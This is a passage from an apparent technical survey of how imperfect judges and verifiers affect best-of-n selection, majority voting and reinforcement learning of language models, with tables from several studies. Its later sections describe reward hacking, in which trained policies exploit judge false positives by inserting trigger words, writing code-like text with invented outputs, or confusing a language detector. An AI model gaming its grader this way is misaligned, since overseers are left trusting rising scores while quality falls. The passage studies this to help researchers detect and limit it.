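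They checked the formula by sampling 1,000 answers to each of a few questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and its predictions were close. The judges were models from the Qwen3 and Llama families, prompted to reason and then give a score from 0 to 10. On one question the judges were almost indistinguishable up to three samples and then diverged. Over the whole GSM8K test set, judges with 4 and 32 billion parameters also tied at low compute but differed visibly at higher compute. A developer who plans to draw 100 samples should therefore collect gold labels for the highest-scoring answers out of 100, rather than rely on the judge's AUC or a trial with four samples.

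Best-of-n is also an inefficient way to use a judge. An alternative is to draw answers one at a time and stop at the first that passes a threshold. In the running example, this takes two samples on average and gives 64%, whereas best-of-2 gives 52%. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the curve is concave, stopping early is at least as accurate as best-of-n for the same average number of samples, although both methods have the same upper limit on accuracy. However, stopping early takes an unpredictable number of samples, and they can't run in parallel.

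### Resampling code until it passes

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found the ceiling in practice in an earlier paper, *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, first circulated as *Inference Scaling fLaws*. They asked whether a weak model could match a strong one by writing programs until one passed the unit tests. Their judge was the original test suite of HumanEval or MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks. The gold labels came from HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests. For most models, they collected at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task.

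Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. One such program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also cut off their decimals, and it passed because the original tests used only whole numbers. For several models, the passing programs were correct less often than a single program from GPT-4o, so no amount of resampling could raise those models to GPT-4o's accuracy.

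Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write more fragile programs. That may be true, but the same trend would appear if it weren't, because a judge with the same error rates has lower precision when the model is weaker.

They also asked how many attempts a developer should make if a wrong program does damage and the developer may return nothing. When a right program scored 1 and a wrong one scored −4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they report, even if computation was free. Their simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B shows why. It treats 58% of the tasks as easy, with 87% of programs right, and 42% as hard, with 13% right, and the tests accept a quarter of the wrong programs. A first attempt produces an accepted right program 56% of the time and an accepted wrong one 11% of the time. But a task whose first two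 programs were rejected is almost certainly hard, so a third attempt produces an accepted right program only 15% of the time and an accepted wrong one 21% of the time. The developer should therefore stop after two attempts if a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good.

The best number of attempts varied between models. Errors accumulated more slowly for the Code Llama and Command families, which allowed many more attempts when wrong answers carried a low penalty. All the tasks were short exercises with human-written tests, so the numbers don't carry over to other code. The ceiling applies to any judge with false positives that resampling can't remove.

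### Majority voting

Majority voting, or self-consistency, is an alternative to best-of-n that needs no judge. It samples n answers and returns the most common final answer. In the treasure example from the introduction, three of the eight answers are right. As long as the fraction and the decimal count as the same answer, the vote succeeds if the five wrong answers are all different and fails if four of them agree.

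Voting is instead limited by how often the model's most frequent answer is right. As n grows, the vote picks the correct answer on nearly every problem where that is the most frequent one, and fails on nearly all the others. If a model answers a problem correctly 40% of the time, the vote's accuracy on it approaches 100% when every wrong answer is less common, and 0% when one wrong answer comes up 45% of the time. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) split its test problems in this way. Where right answers were in the majority, the vote chose correctly more than 99% of the time, so a judge could add almost nothing.

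The vote can fail to help on hard questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on difficult science questions. Voting over 64 samples raised a Llama model's accuracy from 25.2% to 30.5%, but left a Qwen model's accuracy very slightly lower than with a single answer.

Voting also can't work when no two answers are alike, as with essays and most programs. There the judge has no such rival.

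Where voting works, the best use of a judge is usually to combine it with voting, by counting only the answers it accepts. In the running example, suppose that one wrong answer makes up 45% of the samples and the right one 40%. A plain vote would pick the wrong answer. If only accepted answers count, the right answer keeps 32% of the samples (0.40 × 0.80) and the wrong one 13.5% (0.45 × 0.30), so with enough samples the right answer wins almost every time. Accuracy can therefore exceed the 64% ceiling, which applies only to picking a single accepted answer. But the judge must sometimes reject the popular wrong answer, because if it always accepts that answer, the wrong answer keeps its 45% and wins.

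Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested this combination in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*. They trained a judge with 1.5 billion parameters that scores a response without writing any reasoning, and used it to score responses from a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Their weighted vote adds up the scores of the responses that reach the same final answer and returns the answer with the largest total. AIME and LiveBench Math are mathematics benchmarks, and GPQA is a set of hard science questions.

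| 32 samples, accuracy in % | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer, for comparison | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Majority vote | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Best-of-32 | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Weighted vote | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |

The judge alone lost to the vote on three of the four benchmarks, while the weighted vote won on all four. Most of the improvement over a single answer needs no judge. On AIME 2025, the vote adds 14.7 points and the judge's scores add another 2.2. That 2.2-point gain is uncertain because the published error margins of about half a point come from redrawing the 32 samples, not the problems, and one year's AIME has only 30 problems.

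### Equal compute

These comparisons give each method the same number of answers, but a judge also uses compute. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared majority voting with a generative judge, whose written reasoning adds to the cost. For S answers with V verdicts each, they counted the cost as

$$C = S\,(1+\lambda V)$$

where λ is the length of a verdict relative to an answer. Their trained judge had λ = 2 and gave up to 32 verdicts per answer, so one fully judged answer cost as much as 65 answers without a judge.

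The judge matched the vote with a quarter as many answers, but it needed more compute to do so. With Llama-3.1-8B on competition mathematics, the judge needed 8 times the compute to match the vote and 128 times to beat the vote's best result by 3.8%. With the reasoning model QwQ-32B on AIME 2025, it needed 4 times the compute to match the vote and 16 times for a 2.5% improvement. The judge helped most on the hardest problems, where it solved up to 30% more than the vote. These tests were also small, with 128 competition problems and 64 science questions, so gains of 2% or 3% amount to a handful of problems.

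The small judge of Montgomery and colleagues uses so little compute that it changes the calculation. Scoring 32 answers added 2% to the compute needed to write them, while a single round of verdicts from a generative judge added more than 150%. On AIME 2025, combining the vote with the small judge worked better than combining it with the generative judge up to a budget of slightly more than 32 answers. Beyond that, extra answers helped little and the generative judge did better.

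A judge that takes a lot of compute can also be useful if the developer calls it only when it might change the result. *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution* (2026) looked at votes among seven answers. In about 28% of cases, the leader was at most two votes ahead. Replacing one vote with a strong verifier's answer raised accuracy on these close votes by 15.0 points, compared with 4.5 points for another sample from the same model. When all seven answers agreed, the verifier had no effect. Part of the 15-point gain may come from having a stronger model answer the question. *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025) used a trained judge to score two answers and generated more only if the judge rated both as likely wrong. This reached 77% on AIME 2025 with three quarters of the tokens that voting used.

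Equal compute depends partly on which tokens are counted. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), a judge that checked proofs step by step wrote as many tokens per problem as about 8 attempts at solving it, or about 19 attempts if the tokens it read are also counted. When the judge accepted an answer, the answer was right in 92 of 105 cases, pooled over three runs on the same problems. When eight attempts all gave the same answer, it was right in 29 of 35 cases. The difference of five percentage points is less than two problems out of 35, and eight attempts is the smaller of the two estimates of equal compute.

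### The untuned model as a rival

Selection is the natural comparison for a tuned model because training on the same judge optimizes for much the same result. Dorner and colleagues prove a version of this for a judge whose verdict on a given answer never changes. As the KL penalty shrinks towards zero, the best possible policy becomes the base model restricted to the answers the judge accepts. In the running example, that policy's accuracy is 64%, the same as the ceiling for best-of-n. A tuned model can exceed that ceiling if the judge's errors are random, or if training on some questions helps with others, which the proof doesn't cover.

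Suppose that a developer tunes the 40% model and reports 58%. The gain of 18 points is real, but the untuned model reaches 61% with four samples and the same judge. What the training has bought is a lower price per question, since the tuned model needs one answer and no judge. Whether that was worth it depends on how many questions it will answer. If training costs T, an answer from the base model costs c, a judge call costs j and an answer from the tuned model costs c′, then training pays for itself after

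$$Q = \frac{T}{n\,(c+j)-c'}$$

questions. If training costs as much as two million answers, a judge call half as much as an answer, and the tuned model's answers are no longer than the base model's, best-of-4 costs 6 units per question and the tuned model 1. The break-even point is 400,000 questions. If the tuned model writes answers twice as long, it is 500,000. T has to include the answers sampled during training, the judge's verdicts on them and the runs that failed. For tasks with short, comparable answers, the majority vote belongs in the comparison as well, with j set to zero.

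An answer checker can supervise training, where the developer has the answer key, but it can't select answers to new questions. Best-of-n on new questions needs unit tests or a judge that works without a key. This is an advantage of training, but a developer can also use the key to train a judge. Montgomery and colleagues trained their small judge with reference answers, and it then worked without them. A fair test of the tuned model would therefore give the untuned one a judge trained with the same key.

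## How much judge error has training tolerated in experiments?

Whether training on an imperfect judge is worthwhile depends on how much of the gain from perfect rewards it preserves. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) measured this on a coding task in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They scored a model before training, after training on gold rewards, and after training on a judge's rewards.

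The experiment trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, with 374 problems for training and 90 for validation. Each problem has three unit tests. The gold reward was the share of tests the program passed when software ran them. For the judge's reward, a language model read the program and the tests and predicted whether each test would pass. There were two judges, one with 4 billion parameters and one with 30 billion. The grader always ran the tests, whichever reward was used in training.

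| Judge | Checkpoint | Untuned | Gold reward | Judge reward | Share of gold gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30B | Best | 0.487 | 0.900 | 0.871 | 93% |
| 30B | Last | 0.487 | 0.884 | 0.869 | 96% |
| 4B | Best | 0.487 | 0.900 | 0.704 | 53% |
| 4B | Last | 0.487 | 0.884 | 0.652 | 42% |

The last column divides the gain from judge rewards by the gain from gold rewards:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{score with judge rewards} - \text{untuned score}}{\text{score with gold rewards} - \text{untuned score}}$$

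In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues trained a stronger model on a weak model's labels and used a related measure, the performance gap recovered. It is zero at the weak model's score, so a positive value means that the stronger model outperformed the weak one. A positive value in the table means only that training helped, because the measure there is zero at the untuned model's score.

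Both judges accepted more than 90% of the right verdicts on their own policy's programs, but the 4B judge had lower precision. Its policy peaked early, at step 39, then declined while the judge's scores kept rising. Plesner and colleagues say this is consistent with the policy optimizing for the judge's errors, though their curves don't establish it. The 30B run did not show this decline.

### What the format penalty may explain

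These shares are uncertain because each judge had only one training run, and the gap between 0.871 and 0.900 is equivalent to fewer than three of the 90 problems. Each run's score also comes from the checkpoint that did best on those same 90 problems, which tends to inflate the score.

A larger problem is that part of the gain may have little to do with programming. The gold reward included a penalty of −0.25 for answers without a code block, and early in training the model often ran out of tokens before it had written one. A policy that only learned to finish its answers would therefore score higher. The records don't show which of two format rules the judge runs used, but both favoured answers with a code block.

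One of the paper's side experiments suggests how large this effect could be. For each group of answers, the training software had one chance of turning all passed tests into failures and a separate chance of turning all failed tests into passes. With both probabilities at 50%, the test results carried no information about correctness on average (J = 0), but the format penalty stayed intact. The model still peaked at 0.781, 71% of the gold gain and more than with the 4B judge.

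That result comes from a single random seed. Researchers also dispute why some Qwen models improve on random rewards, so formatting isn't the only possible explanation. But if formatting alone can take the model to 0.781, training with the 30B judge recovered about 76% of the remaining gain, and training with the 4B judge recovered none of it.

The share is also unstable when the gold gain is small. On GPQA, the set of hard science questions, Qwen3 8B scored 0.540 untuned and 0.600 after training on gold rewards. Runs with flipped rewards in 5% and 30% of the groups scored 0.604 and 0.603. That is 107% and 105% of the gold gain, but both beat the gold run by less than one question out of 198.

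### Four ways to flip a reward

For their main experiments, Plesner and colleagues flipped real test results at random instead of using a judge. The policy wrote 16 programs per problem, and each ran on three tests, giving a grid of 48 passes and failures. The researchers flipped single entries, a program's whole row, a test's whole column or the entire grid. The table gives the best validation scores when each flip had a 10% chance of happening.

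| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (gold reward) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| The entire grid | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test, for all 16 programs | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| One program, on all three tests | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One entry | 0.854 | 0.875 |
| Untuned model | 0.487 | 0.609 |

All four kinds of flip have the same error rate, but those that affect the whole group at once lowered performance by at most 1.4 points, while the others lowered it by 3.0 to 4.6. The size of the difference is uncertain because most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs, but there is a mathematical reason to expect a difference.

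Flipping an entire grid turns each reward r into 1 − r. The group's average reward becomes one minus the old average, and the standard deviation stays the same. Every GRPO advantage therefore keeps its size and changes its sign. If this happens with probability p, the expected advantage is

$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

At p = 10%, the policy receives 80% of the clean signal on average. When p is below 50%, the expected update still points in the right direction, as long as no answer in the group receives the format penalty and the update stays small. GRPO clips large changes in a token's probability, so the formula no longer holds exactly once changes exceed the clipping limit.

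Flipping individual answers gives the same expected reward but a weaker expected advantage when most answers are right. Suppose 90% of the answers in a large group are right and rewards are 1 or 0. Flipping 10% of the rewards raises their standard deviation, which GRPO divides by, from 0.30 to 0.38. The expected advantage falls to about 62% of its value without flips.

Individual flips also create reward differences between answers that deserve the same reward. If all 16 answers in a group are right, flipping the whole group leaves the rewards equal, so the group produces no update. With individual flips at 10%, at least one answer gets the wrong reward 81% of the time, and the update then pushes the policy in a random direction. Groups where every answer is right become more common as the model improves.

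Plesner and colleagues also varied the chance of flipping the entire grid. Each score below is the average of two late evaluations at fixed steps, which avoids choosing the best checkpoint. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for the difference from the gold runs, in percentage points.

| Groups flipped | J | Score | Share recovered | Difference from gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.890 | 100% | – |
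| 10% | 0.8 | 0.884 | 99% | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.884 | 99% | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.870 | 95% | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.806 | 79% | −13.1 to −3.8 |

With half the groups flipped, the average fell to 0.355, below the untuned model, and the runs differed widely. The intervals for the lower flip rates are consistent with losses of three or four points, and they account for variation between training runs but not for the choice of problems. The revised paper therefore gives no general threshold for tolerable error and is more cautious than its title.

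The shares are far higher than J, whereas in Rad and colleagues' code experiment they were close to it. This is probably because the gold runs had stopped improving by the end, so slower runs could catch up. The unflipped format penalty also preserved part of the gain. At 40%, the score also depends on the metric. The chance of solving a problem in one attempt peaked at 75.6%, compared with 81.4% with gold rewards, but the chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts was 89.4% in both cases.

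By the end, the policy had seen each training problem about 33 times, and all these flips were drawn anew each time. A real checker would usually have repeated its mistakes on the same problem.

### Flipped questions in mathematics

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) found similar tolerance in mathematics in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 problems with PPO, from which GRPO derives. PPO compares each reward with a second network's estimate instead of a group average. They flipped the rewards of all four answers to a question with a chosen probability.

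Gupta and Joshi report that the untuned model scored 4.82% on MATH-500. Its score peaked at 75.85% when trained with clean rewards and at 72.02% when the rewards were flipped on 40% of the questions, which is 95% of the gain from clean rewards. With 50% flipped, the reward was uninformative and training failed. The reported runs cover at most a third of the problem collection, so the policy saw each question at most once and could not learn a recurring error.

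Lv and colleagues thought that rewarding wrong answers might do little harm because those answers might still contain useful reasoning. To test this, they stopped checking answers and instead gave the model 0.025 points each time it wrote one of 40 common reasoning phrases, such as "First I need to", up to a total of 1, with a penalty for repetition. The model peaked at 70.21%, achieving 92% of the clean gain. Its score later fell because its answers became so long that they hit the length limit.

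This experiment changes how to interpret the 95%, because rewards that ignore the answer recovered 92% of the gain. With this model and benchmark, a good judge and a poor one produce barely distinguishable results. Lv and colleagues conclude that training mostly brought out reasoning the model had learned in pretraining. Some of the gain may also come from better formatting, because the checker read only answers inside a required box.

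They also argue that flipping single answers would only make rewards sparser and hardly affect the result, so they flipped whole questions. In the coding experiments, single flips did more damage than whole-question flips. But the two studies used different algorithms, and the extra damage from single flips under GRPO comes partly from dividing by the group's standard deviation.

Not every model was this tolerant. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were flipped for 30% of the questions, although J was 0.4, twice as high as in the successful Qwen run at 40%. Llama also did worse than Qwen when both were trained with clean rewards, and Lv and colleagues restrict their conclusion to models with strong reasoning ability. A positive J therefore did not guarantee improvement, even with random flips.

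### Where errors did more damage

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) replaced reference answers with wrong answers that the model itself had written. Average scores on five mathematics benchmarks were 1.5 points lower than with clean training when 10% of the labels were wrong, and 9.8 points lower when all of them were. Gupta and Joshi explain that these errors differ in kind from flipped rewards, which would explain the apparent conflict between the paper's title and the results above.

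To see why such labels are harmful, suppose the model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 45% of the time. If that wrong answer becomes the reference, the judge rejects every right answer (TPR 0%) and accepts three quarters of the wrong ones (FPR 75%), so J is −0.75 on this question. If the reference were a wrong answer the model never gives, the judge would reject everything, and the model would learn nothing from the question under GRPO. Labels taken from the model's own mistakes are therefore among the worst possible, and they stay wrong each time the question comes up.

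The papers' results differ less than their titles suggest. A loss of 1.5 points at 10% noise is no worse than the losses from single flips in the coding experiments, but the researchers differ on which losses they consider acceptable. The survey by Gupta and Joshi doesn't give the untuned scores for these runs, so the share of the gold gain they achieved is unknown. It does report that the wrong labels pushed pass@k below the untuned model's for every k above 1, meaning the model solved fewer problems than before when it had several attempts.

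El Mansouri and colleagues did use independent random flips, and still lost between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. Again, the survey gives no untuned scores. Unlike the experiments that tolerated more error, their training used a KL penalty, which keeps the model closer to its untuned state when the training signal is weaker, and did not clip large updates. In a short test, restoring clipping raised the noisy result by about 6 points, so some of the loss came from the training setup rather than from the flips alone.

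Other evidence comes from errors that real checkers make. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (C. Zhang, 2026) compared training on MBPP's original tests with training on more thorough ones. The study was preregistered, meaning that Zhang fixed the analysis before seeing the results. Gupta and Joshi report that the original tests accepted 15.3% of the untuned model's programs that the thorough tests rejected, although only about half of those proved wrong on inspection. The original tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.20.

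In that experiment, false positives did not become more common over 800 steps, so the policy was apparently not learning to produce them. This eases the worry about harm from leaky tests, but the experiment also shows that the training reward can be a poor measure of progress. Leaky tests also matter for the MBPP results of Plesner and colleagues. Their gold label was the verdict of the original three tests, so a program that passed those tests by luck counted as correct both in training and in the final measurement.

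Natural false negatives can do lasting harm too. In a study of TinyV, a small verifier, training with an ordinary rule checker ended at 51.82%, compared with 54.46% when TinyV corrected false rejections. Gupta and Joshi cite this as a case where errors first slowed learning and then lowered the final score. They also warn that errors can hurt performance outside the trained task. After Cai and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on noisy mathematics rewards without correction, its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9% to 43.9%.

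### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows how often the judge errs, the training software can adjust the rewards. Cai and colleagues propose two such corrections. Their backward correction replaces the judge's score r̃, which is 0 or 1, with

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \text{FPR}}{J}$$

For the judge in the running example, with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 30%, an accepted answer gets a reward of (1 − 0.3)/0.5 = 1.4 and a rejected one gets −0.6. On average, a right answer then receives 0.8 × 1.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 1 and a wrong one receives 0.3 × 1.4 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0, the same rewards a perfect judge would give.

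The drawback is that the scores vary more. The distance between the two scores is 1/J, so it is 2 in this example but 10 for a judge with a J of 0.1. Small mistakes in the estimated rates also matter more as J shrinks.

The forward correction needs only the false negative rate. It skips the reward and directly multiplies each answer's push on the policy by a weight:

$$w = \begin{cases}\text{FNR} & \text{if the judge accepts the answer}\\ \text{FNR} - 1 & \text{if the judge rejects it}\end{cases}$$

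In the example, FNR is 20%, so accepted answers have a weight of 0.2 and rejected ones −0.8. The average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for a right answer and 0.3 × 0.2 − 0.7 × 0.8 = −0.5 for a wrong one. On average, the update therefore makes wrong answers less probable and doesn't directly change the probability of right ones, which rises because probabilities add up to 1. The average update is J times the clean one, and the method avoids dividing by a small J.

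Researchers can estimate the FNR during training by having a small language model recheck a random sample of the rejected answers. Suppose a rule checker accepts 300 answers and rejects 700, and the small model overturns 6 of 70 sampled rejections. That suggests about 60 false negatives among all 700 rejections, so the estimated FNR is 60 / (300 + 60), or about 17%. This estimate assumes that all the answers the rule checker accepted are correct and that the small model's verdicts are too.

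GRPO can cancel the backward correction completely. The correction only shifts and rescales the scores, and GRPO's normalization undoes both changes by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. In the running example, an accepted answer has an advantage of +1 with or without the correction. Cai and colleagues therefore skip the normalization and use the corrected values directly as advantages.

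Even then, neither correction recovers information lost to the judge's errors. Making the update larger also magnifies its random part, as a higher learning rate would. A correction should therefore help most where the size of the update matters, as it does under a KL penalty. The penalty pulls the policy back towards the untuned model, and the judge's errors don't weaken that pull.

When Cai and colleagues made the judge reject certain answer formats, the forward correction reached 31.2%, compared with 20.4% without it. With real checkers, the improvement over plain rule rewards was only 1.2 to 2.8 points. El Mansouri and colleagues gained up to 6.7 points on mathematics with reward models whose error rates they had estimated from labelled examples.

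The forward correction failed on the labels used by Zhu and Kang, even with the true noise rate. These labels violate the assumption that error rates are the same for every question. J is negative on a mislabelled question, so the update should change direction, but a correction based on the average rate doesn't identify which questions are mislabelled. According to Gupta and Joshi, only rechecking the labels helped. They also note that nobody has tested either correction against false positives that the policy can learn to trigger.

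### Does a more accurate judge train a better model?

Developers usually choose a judge by testing it on a fixed set of labelled answers. *VerifyBench* (Yan et al., 2026) compared such test scores with training results. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse than the untuned model, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

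These thresholds don't apply to other experiments. When Lv and colleagues flipped the judgments on 40% of their questions, the model still gained 67 points from a judge that was only about 60% accurate. Unlike random flips, the errors of a real 81% accurate judge are presumably concentrated on certain questions or kinds of answer, so the number of errors alone isn't enough to predict the result.

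Large differences in judge accuracy can also lead to small differences in training results. The specialized verifier xVerify is far more accurate at classifying answers than Math-Verify, a popular rule checker, but using it as the judge improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. Gupta and Joshi mention a possible reason from the same study. Policies trained with Math-Verify learned to put their final answers in the expected box, which would have eliminated many of the checker's false negatives. A test on fixed answers can't capture this adaptation.

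For open-ended tasks, Lv and colleagues trained three reward models with accuracies of 65%, 75% and 85%, and used each to tune Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4o then compared the tuned models' responses to 200 prompts. The model tuned with the 85% reward model beat the one tuned with the 75% reward model by a net 4% of comparisons, and the one tuned with the 65% reward model by a net 25%. These comparisons don't measure whether any of the tuned models improved on the untuned Qwen2.5-7B.

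The three judges differed in more than accuracy. The least accurate one gave scores clustered around 0.5, with about a third of the variance of the best judge's scores. Lower accuracy and smaller differences between scores may both have contributed to the deficit, and Lv and colleagues could not separate their effects. When they added a small bonus for reasoning phrases to low-scoring responses, the 65% judge's deficit fell from 25% to 8%, although the variance of its scores did not rise.

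Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at contrasts between scores in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. Their judges assessed medical and scientific answers against lists of criteria, giving either a true or false for each criterion or a rating from 0 to 10. The researchers trained two small Qwen models with GRPO, using either a 3B or a 20B judge, and a 120B model graded the results.

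In all four settings, the 20B judge's ratings agreed with the gold labels less often than its true/false verdicts did. Yet policies trained on the ratings scored higher than those trained on the verdicts in seven of eight comparisons. With the 3B judge, policies trained on ratings scored higher in only three of eight. The advantage of ratings with the 20B judge was about 0.011 on a scale with a maximum of 1, and several of the individual differences are no larger than the variation between runs.

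Tied scores are a plausible explanation. GRPO gives two answers the same advantage if their scores are equal, however different the answers are. Suppose six answers in a group of eight score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0. Then 15 of the 28 possible pairs are tied, and the judge gives no preference between the answers in those pairs. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight settings. In seven of them, ratings also reduced the share of completely tied groups, which provide no training signal.

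Breaking ties helps only if the finer distinctions are partly right. Adding random decimals to a judge's scores would remove ties, but the new contrasts would be noise. This may be why ratings helped with the larger judge but not the smaller one. However, Zhang and colleagues did not isolate the effect of ties, and the ratings also differed in other ways, such as being more consistent when the judge repeated its assessment.

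The stronger 20B judge was still the better choice overall. When both judges gave ratings, policies trained with it scored higher in all eight comparisons, by about 0.019 on average. Having the judge give its verdict before its written critique produced the highest average score in 12 of 16 settings, and the benefit was greatest with the 3B judge. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then base its verdict on it.

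## When does the judge's score rise while quality does not?

In the run with the 4B judge, the judge's scores kept rising after the policy's accuracy peaked. This can happen when some feature of a response causes the judge to give false positives and the policy learns to write responses with that feature.

### How an exploitable error grows

Suppose a judge grades every answer correctly, except that it accepts any answer containing a certain phrase. The policy answers 20% of the problems correctly and writes the phrase in 2% of its answers, all of them wrong. The judge then accepts 2 of every 80 wrong answers, so its FPR is 2.5% and its J is 0.975, which is better than the J of the rule checkers described earlier.

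At first the phrase appears by chance, in about one of every seven groups of eight answers. On a hard problem the other seven answers are often all wrong, so the answer with the phrase is the only one that scores 1. GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others −0.38, as if it were the only right answer. The update makes the phrase more probable, so it appears more often in the next batch.

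The phrase also has an advantage over honest problem solving because it earns a reward on every problem, while a method that solves one problem may fail on the next. The equations of Rad and colleagues imply that the phrase eventually prevails over the right answer on problems where it starts out more common.

Later in training, a group might contain four answers with the phrase, two right answers and two ordinary wrong ones. The six accepted answers all get +0.58, so the update no longer favours right answers over answers with the phrase. If the judge also rejects 20% of right answers, right answers score 0.8 on average. Once the group average exceeds 0.8, training makes right answers less likely. When the judge accepts all eight answers, the scores are equal and learning stops.

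By then nearly every wrong answer contains the phrase, so the FPR is close to 100% and J is close to zero, although the judge has not changed. An error rate measured before training depends on how often the untuned model triggers each error, and training changes those frequencies. Gupta and Joshi point out that almost all published error rates come from fixed sets of answers.

### Delay, plateau and collapse in arithmetic

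In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira and colleagues tested this on a task where a program can supply perfect labels. They built specific errors into an otherwise perfect judge and used it to train two base models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and one from the OLMo family, to add and subtract chains of three to six decimal numbers. Each of the 500 training steps used 64 new problems with four answers each. They then tested the models on 500 further problems.

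| Error built into the judge | Qwen pass@1 | OLMo pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
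| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| Untuned model | 20.6% | 16.2% |

Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning, although OLMo was still 13.5 points behind after 500 steps when the judge rejected half of its right answers. Systematic false positives caused either a plateau in accuracy well below the clean result or a collapse. When the judge accepted near misses, its false positive rate rose to almost 100% by about step 50, and the model could learn little more from training after that.

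Even an extreme false negative did less harm. In one test the judge rejected every answer in English, so at first it rejected nearly everything. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to confuse the language detector by repeating English words. Both models then improved at arithmetic, though after a longer delay. A model can escape this kind of error by changing the format of its answers, but not if the judge rejects every answer to a whole class of problems.

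The two plateaus for Qwen overstate the benefit of training. Lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.6 takes the untuned model from 20.6% to 53.3%, most of the way to 64.3%, without any training. However, the "Certainly" model kept its ability to find right answers, solving 90.0% of the problems with 16 attempts, compared with 91.0% for the model trained on clean rewards.

### Why one word was worse than another

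The models learned the behaviour that went with the rewarded word as well as the word itself. When the word was "Certainly", the model opened politely and then mostly worked through the sum correctly. When it was "python", the model wrote code-like text and made up a number as the program's output.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage. For a trigger t, it is

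$$C(t)=\mathbb{E}\big[A_{\text{gold}}(y)\mid y\text{ contains }t\big]$$

where A_gold(y) is the advantage that answer y would get from gold rewards, averaged over the answers that contain the trigger. If the policy is right 20% of the time, a right answer has an advantage of +2 and a wrong one −0.5 in a large group. A trigger whose answers are right 40% of the time then has a conditional advantage of 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 0.5 = +0.5. If only 5% of its answers are right, the value is about −0.4.

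The researchers then trained about 60 models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. All the phrases appeared in 5% to 15% of the untuned model's answers. Four of the runs show the pattern:

| Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| +0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| +0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

Common phrases that accompanied wrong answers caused collapse. In the last run, for example, the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of solving the problem. Rarer phrases that accompanied wrong answers usually disappeared as the model learned to solve the problems without them. Phrases that accompanied right answers led to plateaus whether they were common or rare, because training on right answers also made them more common.

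Egashira and colleagues present the conditional advantage and the initial frequency as separate factors in the damage. Gupta and Joshi summarize the damage as following the product of the two, which is a useful shorthand but doesn't fully match the table. The products for the two negative phrases are −0.008 and −0.017, yet one run was almost unharmed and the other lost everything. The product also ranks the harmless phrase below both of the phrases that caused plateaus. Around a certain frequency, a small difference seems to decide whether a harmful phrase spreads or disappears.

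The outcome also depends on how reliably the judge makes the error. When it accepted "python" answers only 80% of the time, training slowed a great deal but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the policy stopped exploiting the error and learned almost as well as with clean rewards. A right answer always earned the reward in that run, so solving the problem earned more reward on average than exploiting the error.

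A judge that initially accepts fewer wrong answers can do more damage. The researchers halved the range of near misses that the judge accepted, allowing only those above the right number or only those below it. This lowered the initial false positive rate but made the outcome worse, especially for OLMo, probably because the policy learned to overestimate or underestimate.

The same judge can also ruin one model's training without harming another's. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so it never triggered that error. But it collapsed when the judge accepted near misses at any tolerance except the narrowest, perhaps because it could already produce nearly correct answers.

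The main pattern held across three random seeds, three training algorithms and a repeat with the much larger OLMo3-32B, but it comes from one arithmetic task with errors the researchers designed. Real judges may have several weaknesses at once, and those weaknesses may depend on the question as well as the answer.

### Overoptimization of reward models

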